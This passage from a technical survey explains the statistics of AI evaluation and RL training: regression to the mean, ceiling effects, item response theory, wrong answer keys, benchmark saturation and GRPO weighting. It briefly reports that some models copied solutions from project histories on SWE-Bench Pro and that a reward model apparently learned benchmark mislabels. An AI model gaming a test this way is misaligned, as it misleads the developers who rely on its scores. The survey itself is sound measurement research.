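The evidence that the model learns some prompts slowly is stronger than the evidence for which prompts those are. Chakma and colleagues combined the five runs in different ways for the 292 prompts that the model solved in no more than 10% of 128 rollouts. Chen and colleagues' rule, which drops a prompt if any run never produced a correct answer to it, left 74 prompts. Dropping a prompt only if none of the five runs produced a correct answer left 228. Using any one run alone left between 145 and 150.

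More runs make the strict rule more selective but not more accurate. A prompt needs a pass rate close to zero to score below the threshold in every run, but such a prompt is also the most likely to have a run with no correct answers, and the rule then discards it. With enough runs, no prompts would be left. Chen and colleagues used three runs, so their list was probably less affected than the list of 74. The model solved 116 of the 218 discarded prompts at least once in the 128 rollouts, so not all of them were impossible.

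Chakma and colleagues then measured how much of the disagreement between runs came from training. They evaluated one saved copy of the model twice, with 32 rollouts per prompt each time, and compared the two lists of hard prompts. Of the prompts on at least one list, 79.8% were on both, compared with 75.1% for copies from different training runs. Resampling a single unchanged model therefore reproduced about 81% of the disagreement (20.2 out of 24.9 percentage points).

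They predict this agreement from q, the probability that a prompt with true pass rate p appears on the list in one evaluation. The prompt appears on both of two lists with probability q² and on at least one with probability 2q − q². They average each of these probabilities over the estimated distribution of true pass rates, then divide the first average by the second to get the expected agreement.

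| Rollouts per prompt | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.81 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 |
| 2,111 | 0.95 |

The last two rows are projections beyond the 128 rollouts that Chakma and colleagues used to fit the method. They also predicted agreement for 40 and 64 rollouts before measuring it, and both measurements were about 0.03 higher than predicted, so somewhat fewer than 242 rollouts may be enough. The number would differ for another model or dataset, because it depends on how many prompts lie close to the threshold. Agreement also depends on how a developer uses the rollouts. A single estimate from 128 rollouts gave an agreement of 0.877, while splitting them into four blocks of 32 and requiring a low score in every block gave 0.791.

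Noise also accounts for part of the gradient evidence. A hard prompt has few correct rollouts to average, so its estimated gradient is less precise and less similar to other gradients. In Chakma and colleagues' data, the gradients of easy prompts were 2.33 times as similar to one another as those of unlearnable prompts. With 11 correct rollouts for every prompt, the ratio fell to 1.54. Only 28 of the 71 unlearnable prompts had that many correct rollouts, and they were presumably the easier ones, so the ratio for the whole group remains uncertain. Chen and colleagues' estimates should have been less noisy, because they drew 1,000 rollouts per prompt for this analysis, while Chakma and colleagues drew 200.

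Chakma and colleagues cut answers off at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), where the other experiment allowed 5,120, and trained for 12 passes through the data instead of 50. When they evaluated the model again with the longer limit, the list changed no more than it did in an ordinary repeat. They did not repeat the training with the longer limit, though, so the exact learning speeds may differ under it. Both papers report slow learning, but the evidence does not support the stronger claim that these prompts cannot improve. Chen and colleagues themselves noticed that some of them suddenly improved under longer training, while performance on the validation problems fell.

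### Measuring again before training

Regression to the mean distorts measured gains when a developer uses the same rollouts to sort the prompts and to set their baselines. The developer can avoid this by drawing two sets of rollouts before training, using the first to sort the prompts and the second as the baseline. In the example at the start of this section, the prompts that failed all 8 rollouts in the first set would score about 10% in the second, so a follow-up score of 10% would correctly count as no gain.

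This works if the errors in the two sets are independent. Fresh rollouts make errors due to luck independent, but a faulty check that rejects the same correct answer every time causes the same error in both sets. Some prompts will also still be sorted into the wrong group, which makes real differences between the groups look smaller than they are. If we regress each prompt's gain on its score from the separate set, the expected slope is β × σ²/(σ² + δ²). If error accounts for 20% of the variance in those scores, a true slope of −0.5 would look like −0.4.

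A second option is an untrained control. The developer sorts the prompts, measures the original model again, and subtracts any change in its score from the trained model's change. *Intervention differential effects and regression to the mean* (Beggs, Briscoe and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea on simulated weight-loss programmes that admitted only people with a body mass index of at least 30. Without a control group, two established methods found a dependence on initial weight in every simulated trial, even though everyone had benefited equally. Adding a control group reduced the false-positive rate to between 5% and 7%, but did not make it possible to recover the correct size of a real dependence.

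Controls are much easier to run in AI than in medicine, because a developer who has saved the original model can sample it again on the same prompts as often as the budget allows, while a doctor cannot return patients to their condition before treatment.

Clifton and Clifton recommend regression on the baseline, also known as analysis of covariance. It fits the equation

follow-up = a + b × baseline + c × group,

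where group is 1 for trained cases and 0 for controls. The coefficient c estimates the average effect of training after allowing for chance differences between the groups' baselines. The equation assumes that training has the same effect at every baseline, so in this form it cannot show whether the effect varies. A researcher can relax the assumption by letting b differ between the trained and untrained cases. Noise in the baseline flattens both lines by the same proportion, so the difference between their slopes is still expected to be zero when the effect doesn't depend on the baseline.

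### Oldham's correlation and the ceiling

The statistician P. D. Oldham proposed in 1962 that researchers compare the gain with the average of the two scores instead of with the baseline. The error e₁ then pushes the average up and the gain down, while e₂ pushes both up, and if the errors are equally variable these effects cancel. Writing x for the baseline and y for the follow-up:

cov(y − x, (x + y)/2) = (var(y) − var(x)) / 2

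The two covariances between x and y cancel, leaving only the difference between the variances, so Oldham's correlation is zero exactly when follow-up scores are as spread out as baseline scores. When follow-up scores are less spread out, the correlation is negative, which researchers read as a sign that weak starters gained more.

A ceiling can also make Oldham's correlation negative. Suppose that training would add 20 points to each of three models that start at 50%, 70% and 90%, but scores cannot exceed 100%. The models finish at 70%, 90% and 100%. The variance falls from 267 to 156, and Oldham's correlation is −0.82. The strongest model gained fewer points only because it reached the maximum score, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude that training had taught it less.

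Other changes in spread mislead in the opposite direction. If some prompts respond to training better than others for reasons unrelated to their baselines, the follow-up variance grows and the correlation becomes positive. Selecting cases by their baselines has a similar effect, because it narrows the initial spread and the scores spread out again later. In Beggs and colleagues' simulated weight-loss programmes, this selection turned a true correlation of −0.39 into +0.13. Pass rates add a further difficulty because their error variance, p(1 − p)/n, shrinks as prompts approach 100%.

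### When correcting the slope makes it worse

The statistician Nils Blomqvist proposed removing the effect of noise from the slope directly. If k is the share of baseline variance that comes from error, then

corrected slope = (measured slope + k) / (1 − k).

With k = 0.2, a measured slope of −0.2 becomes 0, and a measured slope of −0.36 becomes −0.2. In simulations of 500 growing children, Chiolero and colleagues found that the method gave the right answer on average only when k was correct. Medical researchers often have no repeated measurements from which to estimate k, but AI developers can estimate the error variance from their rollouts. If a prompt's measured pass rate over n rollouts is x, then x(1 − x)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate.

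Fontanari and Santos argue that researchers may still do better without the correction, because an estimate that is right on average can be far off in a single study. In their simulations of blood pressure in 100 patients, the corrected slope had about twice the variance of the uncorrected one. It was often further from the true value, especially when that value was close to −1, where regression to the mean hardly biases the uncorrected slope.

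They more harshly criticize another method, which Berry and colleagues published in 1984 and which is popular in ecology. It requires no information about measurement error and always raises the slope by one minus the correlation between the two scores. This can create a false dependence on the baseline or hide a real one.

Fontanari and Santos recommend leaving the slope uncorrected and comparing it with −k, its expected value when the effect doesn't depend on the baseline. In one of their simulated samples, error made up 31% of the baseline variance, so −k was −0.31. The slope was −0.42, with a 95% interval from −0.57 to −0.29. That interval includes −0.31, so noise alone could explain the result. A researcher who compared the slope with zero would instead conclude that the treatment worked better in patients with higher blood pressure.

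This test also depends on k, so using it still requires knowing how noisy the measurements are. Much of the extra variation in Blomqvist's estimate comes from dividing by 1 − k, which increases the slope and its error by the same factor. Adding prompts makes Blomqvist's estimate more precise but does not reduce the bias in the uncorrected slope, so the case against correction is strongest for small samples.

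### The proportional recovery rule

Stroke researchers have argued for years over whether a relationship between patients' baseline function and their gains is a law of biology. In 2008, Prabhakaran and colleagues reported that most patients regain about 70% of the arm function they have lost, measured on a scale with a maximum of 66 points. Later studies found similar proportions, and some reported that initial scores explained more than 90% of the variation in recovery.

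Hope, Friston and colleagues (2018), in *Recovery after stroke*, showed that a ceiling on scores could produce such numbers without any measurement noise. They simulated patients who all recovered exactly 33 points, except that no score could exceed 66. The correlation between baseline and recovery was −0.90, although they had not simulated proportional recovery. When they shuffled the final scores among the patients, the correlation was still −0.88. The ceiling had made the final scores much less variable than the initial ones, so the difference between them depended mostly on the initial scores.

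Removing patients who do not fit the rule further strengthens the correlation between baseline and recovery. In one study of 30 patients, excluding seven moved it from −0.49 to −0.95, while the correlation between baseline and final score fell slightly, from 0.80 to 0.75. Hope and colleagues said that these correlations could not establish the rule, but did not say it was wrong.

Other critics had simulated random recoveries, found a proportional pattern and attributed it to mathematical coupling. Chong and colleagues reply that the pattern came from a ceiling in those simulations, which did not let anyone recover more than they had lost. The pattern disappears when the ceiling is removed. They add that the ceiling is partly real, since patients rarely end up better than they were before the stroke, and conclude that the rule is valid but unsurprising.

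Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, compared the rule with rival models by predicting the final scores of patients they had left out when fitting each model. In three datasets, the rule predicted better than constant recovery with a ceiling, which is good evidence against that alternative. More flexible curves often did about as well as the rule. The rule explained between 35% and 56% of the variation in final scores, far less than the headline figures for recovery, because final scores vary less than recoveries do and the same prediction errors therefore leave a larger share of the variation unexplained. Goldsmith and colleagues also excluded patients classed as non-recoverers, so these results describe only part of the patient population.

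Clinicians still use the rule. The 2025 study *Predictive value of motor-evoked potentials for upper limb functional outcomes* divides each patient's recovery by the points still available, the same calculation as normalised gain, and describes this as accounting for the ceiling effect. The adjustment works only if recovery is proportional to what the patients lost.

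## How a test stops distinguishing strong models

A patient who has reached 66 points on the stroke scale can keep improving without their score changing, as can a model that already answers nearly every question on a test correctly. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, explains why a test becomes less useful well before anyone gets full marks. It assigns an ability to each test-taker and a difficulty to each question, or item, and estimates both from the individual answers.

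### Ability, difficulty and the shape of the curve

In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a model with ability θ passes an item of difficulty b with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

The difference θ − b is therefore the log-odds of success. The model passes half the time when its ability equals the difficulty, 88% of the time when its ability is 2 higher, and 98% of the time when its ability is 4 higher.

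More elaborate versions give each item up to three further parameters:

- Discrimination, a, multiplies θ − b. On an item with high discrimination, the pass rate rises steeply around the item's difficulty.
- The guessing floor, c, is the pass rate of a very weak model, such as 25% on a question with four options.
- The upper asymptote, d, is the pass rate of an arbitrarily strong model.

With all of them, p = c + (d − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

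*An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model* (Barton and Lord, 1981) added the last parameter, the upper asymptote, to allow for careless mistakes by able students. It improved the fit in only two of four data sets, and the students' estimated abilities generally stayed the same. On AI tests, the upper asymptote can also account for wrong answer keys, which stop strong models from passing an item.

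### Why easy items are little help

An item's information measures how precisely one answer to it locates a model's ability. In the Rasch model it takes three steps to derive.

1. The log of the probability of the result is ln p if the model passes and ln(1 − p) if it fails.
2. As ability rises, p rises with slope p(1 − p). The slopes of the two logs are therefore 1 − p and −p.
3. Information is the average squared slope, p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

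An item that the model passes half the time has information of 0.25. An item it passes 98% of the time has about 0.02, so it takes 13 such items to match one at 50%. The information from independent items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. With a hundred items, the standard error in log-odds is 0.2 at a 50% pass rate and 0.71 at 98%.

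Guessing and wrong answer keys further reduce the information an item gives. With either one included, information is the squared slope of p divided by p(1 − p). If guessing sets a floor of 25%, an item whose difficulty matches the model's ability has information of 0.15 instead of 0.25. If wrong keys lower the upper asymptote to 97%, an item that the model would otherwise pass 98% of the time loses about 61% of the little information it had.

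### How many items a comparison needs

Suppose that training raises a model's log-odds of success by 0.70, which roughly doubles its odds. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this gain (80% power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If the original and trained models answer separate sets of independent items, each set needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

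items, where p₀ and p₁ are the pass rates before and after training.

| Before | After | Separate items, per model | Same items for both (correlation 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.9% | 130 | 65 |
| 90% | 94.8% | 480 | 250 |
| 98% | 99% | 2,300 | 1,220 |

Scores near the ceiling are less noisy, but the gain in points shrinks faster than the noise does. For a small log-odds gain s, the formula becomes n ≈ 15.7/(s² × p(1 − p)), so the number of items needed is inversely proportional to p(1 − p), the information in each item.

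The last column shows the saving when both models answer the same items. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for this design, which replaces the sum in square brackets with

p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁) − 2ρ√(p₀(1 − p₀) × p₁(1 − p₁)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' results on the same item. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, the paired design reduced the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15. But for a log-odds gain of s, ρ cannot exceed e^(−s/2), which is 0.70 for a rise from 98% to 99%. It reaches that limit only if the model still gets right every item it got right before training. Even then, detecting the rise takes about 780 items.

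Kotawala also warns about a shortcut that gives about half the number of test items needed. Some common calculators return a sample size based on the variance of one model's score, and multiplying it by 1 − ρ leaves out the other model's variance. To compare pass rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 items, while the correct number is 1,028.

Small tests have a stricter limit. In a paired comparison, only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If training has no effect, five such items will all favor the same model 6.25% of the time, and six will do so 3.1% of the time, so an exact test at the 5% level needs at least six. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out that a comparison on 60 tasks therefore cannot detect a gain of less than 10 points. A model that fails only five of the 60 tasks before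 training therefore cannot show a significant improvement, even if it solves all five afterward.

For larger tests, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the smallest gain that a study has an 80% chance of detecting: 2.80 × √(D/n), where D is the share of items on which the models disagree and n is the number of items. With 500 items and disagreement on 4% of them, this is 2.5 points, which is more than the 2 points that a model starting at 98% can gain.

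All these figures assume that the questions are independent. Those in MGSM are not, because it repeats the same school mathematics questions in many languages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for this repetition made the standard error 1.88 times as large. MGSM's 2,500 questions therefore measured a single score about as precisely as 700 independent questions would.

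Drawing several answers per question can recover some precision by reducing the noise from randomness in the model's answers, but it doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where true pass rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a second answer to each question cuts the variance of the score by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The benefit may be larger in paired comparisons. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in the answers is typically the bigger source of noise in these comparisons, so averaging it away can make it possible to detect differences several times smaller.

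### Wrong keys and false ceilings

Wrong answer keys cap scores just as faulty automatic checks do, so if 3% of the keys are wrong, a perfect model scores about 97%. More generally, let ε be the share of wrong keys, p the model's pass rate on the sound items, and m the rate at which its answers match the wrong keys. Then

score = (1 − ε) × p + ε × m.

Once p has reached 100%, the score can rise only if m rises, meaning the model gives more of the wrong answers in the answer key. It might learn them from leaked test questions or from training data with the same mistakes.

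Wrong keys also cause a growing share of the recorded failures as models improve. With 3% of keys wrong and m at zero, they cause 13% of the failures of a model that passes 80% of the sound items, and 76% of the failures of a model that passes 99%, so a developer who studies the stronger model's failures will mostly be studying mistakes in the test.

Recent audits found very different error rates, partly because they looked in different places:

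- MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) matched 373 of its questions to an earlier expert review, which had marked 9 of them (2.4%) as flawed.
- HH-RLHF contains pairs of AI responses with a human label for the better one. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 suspicious pairs among 8,552 in the test set, and an AI judge confirmed 191 wrong labels. At least two of three AI judges agreed on 118 of the errors, and all three agreed on 38.
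- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems that experts had already screened. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. It found material faults in 59.4% of them, which is about 16% of the whole test even if every other problem is sound.
- FrontierMath is a test of advanced mathematics from the research group Epoch AI. According to Digital Applied (2026), Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the 350 problems, corrected 135 and removed 12. Scores then rose for all models, while their ranking stayed much the same.

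Errors in a test can lower scores considerably, even for models far below the maximum score. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked and revised Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose question or answer had been wrong.

Item response theory can help find such errors. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They fitted each item's curve twice, once with the upper asymptote fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. If the second curve fits better, stronger models are less likely to agree with the answer key, which suggests that the key is wrong. This method flagged 874 items, of which 81% were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with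 3% of the rest. One flagged item is about business etiquette in Japan, and the answer marked as better is that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

An AI model combined the judgments of several strong models to decide which flagged items were wrong, so a misconception that strong models share could be mistaken for an error in the answer key. But the method also produced evidence that a model can learn a test's mistakes. Reward models score responses in reinforcement learning. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the suspected wrong labels on the preference benchmarks 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel think its 40 million training pairs may have overlapped with the benchmarks' sources, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks, but the model's answers alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

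### How many benchmarks are saturated?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks. Its index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. For a test of n items, it calculates

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)]/√n)

and then takes e^(−R²) as the saturation index. The index is 1 when the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The study classes saturation as high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the very high group.

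The formula divides by √n where an ordinary standard error would divide by n, so that a few very large tests do not dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 90% on 10,000 questions and the fifth best scores 88%. The index is 0.82, which counts as high saturation. With the ordinary standard error, the gap would be 4.5 standard errors and the index would be almost zero. When the researchers switched to the ordinary standard error, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking from least to most saturated barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The ranking is therefore much more trustworthy than the count of 29.

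In a joint analysis, a benchmark's age and its number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, but the trend with age alone was not statistically significant. The link with the number of items is partly due to how the index is calculated, since having more items lowers the index for any given gap between models. Benchmarks that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of similar age.

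Several features meant to protect benchmarks from saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with open-ended questions saturated about as much as multiple-choice ones, and those with varied questions saturated about as much as those built from a template. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant than English ones, but they were also 16 months newer on average, which may explain the difference. Keeping the test questions private did not seem to help either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, too few to rule out a benefit.

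A high index doesn't mean that models have mastered the task, because the formula doesn't include the maximum score. The study calls a benchmark stagnant if its top models are indistinguishable but still below the highest score that seems attainable. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives one reason scores might plateau below 100%. If the right output depends on information missing from the prompt, such as a reader's taste, no model can predict it perfectly. Using the same index, he found that saturated mathematics benchmarks had nearly perfect top scores, while most writing benchmarks were saturated well below the maximum. That fits his theory, but noisy grading of essays could produce the same pattern.

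Saturation also depends on which model takes the test. *SimGuide* (Shah, 2026) tested three models on 47 planning tasks, such as booking travel for a user with conflicting preferences, and varied how the prompt described the user. It compared its main format with five alternatives and calculated the smallest difference each comparison could reliably detect.

| Model | Average score with the main format | Tasks with a perfect score | Comparisons resolved |
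|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.0% | 2 of 47 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.8% | 8 of 47 | 3 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.4% | 35 of 47 | 2 of 5 |

One alternative added examples of the user's past decisions. This raised Llama's score by 9.4 points, GPT-4o's by about 3 and Claude's by 0.2, but only Llama's gain was large enough for the test to detect reliably. Shah claimed in an earlier version of the study that such examples always help, but withdrew this after correcting his evaluation. Claude answered each task once and the other models five times, so some of its lost comparisons may be due to extra noise. However, Claude's average score was already less than 5 points below the maximum, so no format could have raised it by more than that.

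Shah also checked whether the examples helped more on tasks with more headroom. When he estimated headroom from the same scores he used to calculate the gain, the correlation was 0.48. With separate scores it fell to 0.24, so about half of the apparent relationship was regression to the mean.

### Harder items and adaptive tests

The obvious remedy is a harder test. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus scored 91.3% on it and Qwen Plus scored 90.4%. On SuperGPQA, a harder successor, their scores were more than 20 points apart.

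The ceiling probably doesn't explain all of that difference. A gap of 0.9 points at this level is about 0.11 in log-odds. In the Rasch model, a log-odds gap of that size produces a difference of at most 2.7 points on any test whose items are equally difficult. Sampling noise may have hidden part of the gap on GPQA. SuperGPQA also covers 285 disciplines, so it probably tests knowledge that GPQA leaves out. A developer who switches to a harder test may therefore be measuring a somewhat different ability.

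Hard items are expensive to write and difficult to check, as the 42% error rate in FrontierMath suggests. They also may not stay hard for long. Leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro, the intended successor to SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Part of that rise may not reflect programming skill. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

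Adaptive testing uses existing items more efficiently. After each answer, the procedure updates its estimate of the model's ability and chooses the item that is most informative at that level, so a model that keeps succeeding gets harder items. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cites a method that reduces the number of items by up to 90%. But the procedure requires a difficulty estimate for every item in advance, which new benchmarks and safety tests often lack. It also cannot help if even the hardest items are too easy.

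Estimating how difficult each question is requires answers from many models, but only tens or hundreds may be available. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, note that asking one model the same question repeatedly reduces noise but does not add a new test-taker. Their method can use the probability that a model assigns to the correct option, if the test interface reveals it, alongside right-or-wrong results. In their simulations, adding models with these probabilities improved the difficulty estimates more efficiently than adding models with only right-or-wrong results.

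Wang and colleagues' Dynamic Boundary Evaluation creates new items when the existing ones are too easy or too hard. It looks for prompts that a model passes about half the time, where information is highest. They applied it to refusing harmful requests, avoiding over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), following detailed instructions, and sticking to a correct answer when a user pushes back. The procedure has three stages:

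1. Nine reference models attempt each item in a starting collection 40 times. The researchers keep items that at least one of these models passes between 20% and 80% of the time, and fit a Rasch model to estimate the difficulties.
2. A new model takes an adaptive test drawn from this collection.
3. If its estimated ability lies outside the reference models' range, a search program combines simple requests with features that make them harder, such as a role-play story or a length limit. It favours combinations with a pass rate close to 50%. The reference models then attempt the new items so that the researchers can estimate their difficulties too.

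To test the search, Wang and colleagues ran it on each reference model. Stronger models received harder items, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.97 across the four categories. Some searches missed their target. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, the program found items for refusing harmful requests with an average predicted pass rate of 83%.

This precision takes a lot of computation. For one new model in one category, fifty new items require 18,000 responses from the nine reference models, in addition to the search itself. Three of the four categories also rely on AI judges, whose systematic errors do not average out over repeated attempts.

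### Putting old and new tests on one scale

A score of 60% on a new, harder test cannot be compared directly with 95% on an old one. Estimating abilities separately from each test does not solve the problem, because each test's ability scale has its own arbitrary zero point. In the Rasch model, adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the pass rates unchanged. To link the two scales, researchers need something common to both tests, usually shared items or models.

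For example, suppose an old item has difficulty 0 and a reference model passes it 73% of the time. The reference model's ability is then 1. If it passes a new item 27% of the time, that item's difficulty is 2. A stronger model that passes the new item half the time has an ability of 2, and its expected pass rate on the old item is 88%. In practice, researchers use many items and models, and hold the old difficulties fixed while they estimate the new ones. If items also differ in discrimination, researchers must match the unit of the scale as well as its zero point.

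This works only if the shared items and models behave the same way in both settings. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from two public leaderboards and found systematic shifts in ability between the leaderboards' testing procedures. If a developer changes the prompt format or the grading along with the items, part of the apparent gain may come from the new procedure.

Ability estimates also become less reliable outside the range of the reference models. In Wang and colleagues' test of refusing harmful requests, the reference models' abilities ran from −0.76 to 1.05. Another model, Falcon-H1R-7B, scored 4.91 on the adaptive test and 3.60 on the full starting collection of items. After the search added harder items, its estimate was 3.28 with the full collection and 3.12 with only the items from the adaptive test. The reported standard errors of these last two estimates, 0.03 and 0.05,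 look too small because they leave out error in the estimated item difficulties and in the Rasch model itself.

### What statistics can recover from scores at the limit

A score is censored if it shows only that the true value lies at or beyond some limit. The standard way to analyze such data is the tobit model. It assumes that every case has an underlying score with no upper limit, normally distributed around a predicted value μ with standard deviation σ. The recorded score equals the underlying score up to the limit L, and equals L for anything higher. Fitting the model treats a recorded score of L only as evidence that the underlying score is at least L, which has probability 1 − Φ((L − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

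In the earlier example, three models would each gain 20 points without a ceiling, but their recorded gains are 20, 20 and 10. An ordinary regression treats the last gain as exactly 10, while a tobit regression treats it as 10 or more. With many such cases, the tobit regression can recover the average gain of 20 if the strongest models follow the same pattern as the others. This cannot be checked from the scores at the limit, because the strongest model would have the same score whether it had gained 10 points or 40.

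Test percentages rarely fit the tobit model well. The model assumes that scores rise steadily until they stop at the limit, but each further point becomes harder to gain as a score approaches 100%. If an AI model moves from 98% to 99%, it never reaches the limit, so a tobit model treats the one-point gain as its full improvement, although its log-odds have risen by 0.70. If wrong answer keys hold the real limit at 97%, setting L to 100% misses the censoring. An item response model describes the gradual flattening better and can include an upper asymptote for faulty items.

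No method can precisely estimate a model's ability from a perfect score alone. A model that passes all 300 items of a test could plausibly have a true pass rate anywhere from 99% to 100%, or log-odds anywhere from 4.6 to infinity. A Bayesian analysis gives a finite estimate by assuming that some abilities are more likely than others, but that assumption largely determines the estimate. To tell two models with perfect scores apart, a developer needs items that at least one of them sometimes fails.

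## Why reinforcement learning improves some prompts more than others

Most current methods for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) compare a model's successes with its failures on the same prompt, so the model can learn directly only from prompts that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

### One step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which most of the studies below use or modify. One step on one prompt works like this:

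1. The model writes G rollouts, often 8 or 16.
2. An automatic check gives each rollout a reward R, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, μ, from each reward.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ. This gives the rollout's advantage, (R − μ)/σ.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters to make rollouts with positive advantages more probable and rollouts with negative advantages less probable.

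Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one has −0.58. The advantages across the group always add up to zero.

If all eight rollouts are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on that training step.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the size of the update in all other cases. Let s₊ be the average direction in which the parameters must move to make the correct rollouts more probable, and s₋ the same for the incorrect ones.

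1. A share μ of the rollouts is correct, each with advantage (1 − μ)/σ. The remaining 1 − μ have advantage −μ/σ.
2. The average over the group is therefore μ(1 − μ)/σ × (s₊ − s₋).
3. When rewards are 0 or 1, σ² equals μ(1 − μ), so the update is σ × (s₊ − s₋).

With k correct rollouts out of G, σ is √(k(G − k))/G. It is largest when the group splits evenly.

### The chance of a mixed group

If a prompt's pass rate is p, all G rollouts succeed with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of getting at least one success and one failure is therefore

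1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 8 rollouts, a prompt at 1% gives a signal about once in every 13 visits, and so does a prompt at 99%.

Groups without a signal are common. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection and found that 44% of groups of 8 would be all correct or all wrong. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the number of prompts with all-correct groups kept rising as the model improved, so fewer prompts in each batch had any effect. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups had no signal at the worst point of training.

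The same thing can happen in safety training. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), GRPO on 30 prompts produced no learning, and the researchers had to enlarge the set to 1,000. They attribute the failure to the possibility that a harmful request elicited eight refusals that all earned the full reward. They did not report how often this happened, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

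### How the weighting favours some prompts

Several methods change step 4, the division by the spread, and so change which mixed groups count most.

- Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which makes the update proportional to σ² instead of σ.
- Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, divide by the mean reward in most of their training. The update is then proportional to 1 − μ, the share of failures.
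- Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, keep GRPO's advantages but multiply them by (1 − μ)^γ, where γ is usually 0.5. This shrinks the updates from prompts that the model mostly solves.

The table gives the number that multiplies s₊ − s₋ under each method. A developer can rescale a whole column by changing the learning rate, so only the ratios within a column matter.

| Correct out of 8 | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Division by the mean | F-GRPO (γ = 0.5) |
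|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

GRPO gives more weight to very hard and very easy prompts than Dr. GRPO does, because it divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math this division raises these prompts' share of the total update from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulated training run, GRPO improved performance on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

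When groups are small, the weighting matters less than the shortage of groups with both successes and failures. With very large groups, GRPO's average update at a pass rate of 1% is 20% of its update at 50%, while Dr. GRPO's is only 4%. With 8 rollouts per group, the figures are 5.6% and 4%, because most groups at a 1% pass rate contain no successes to reweight.

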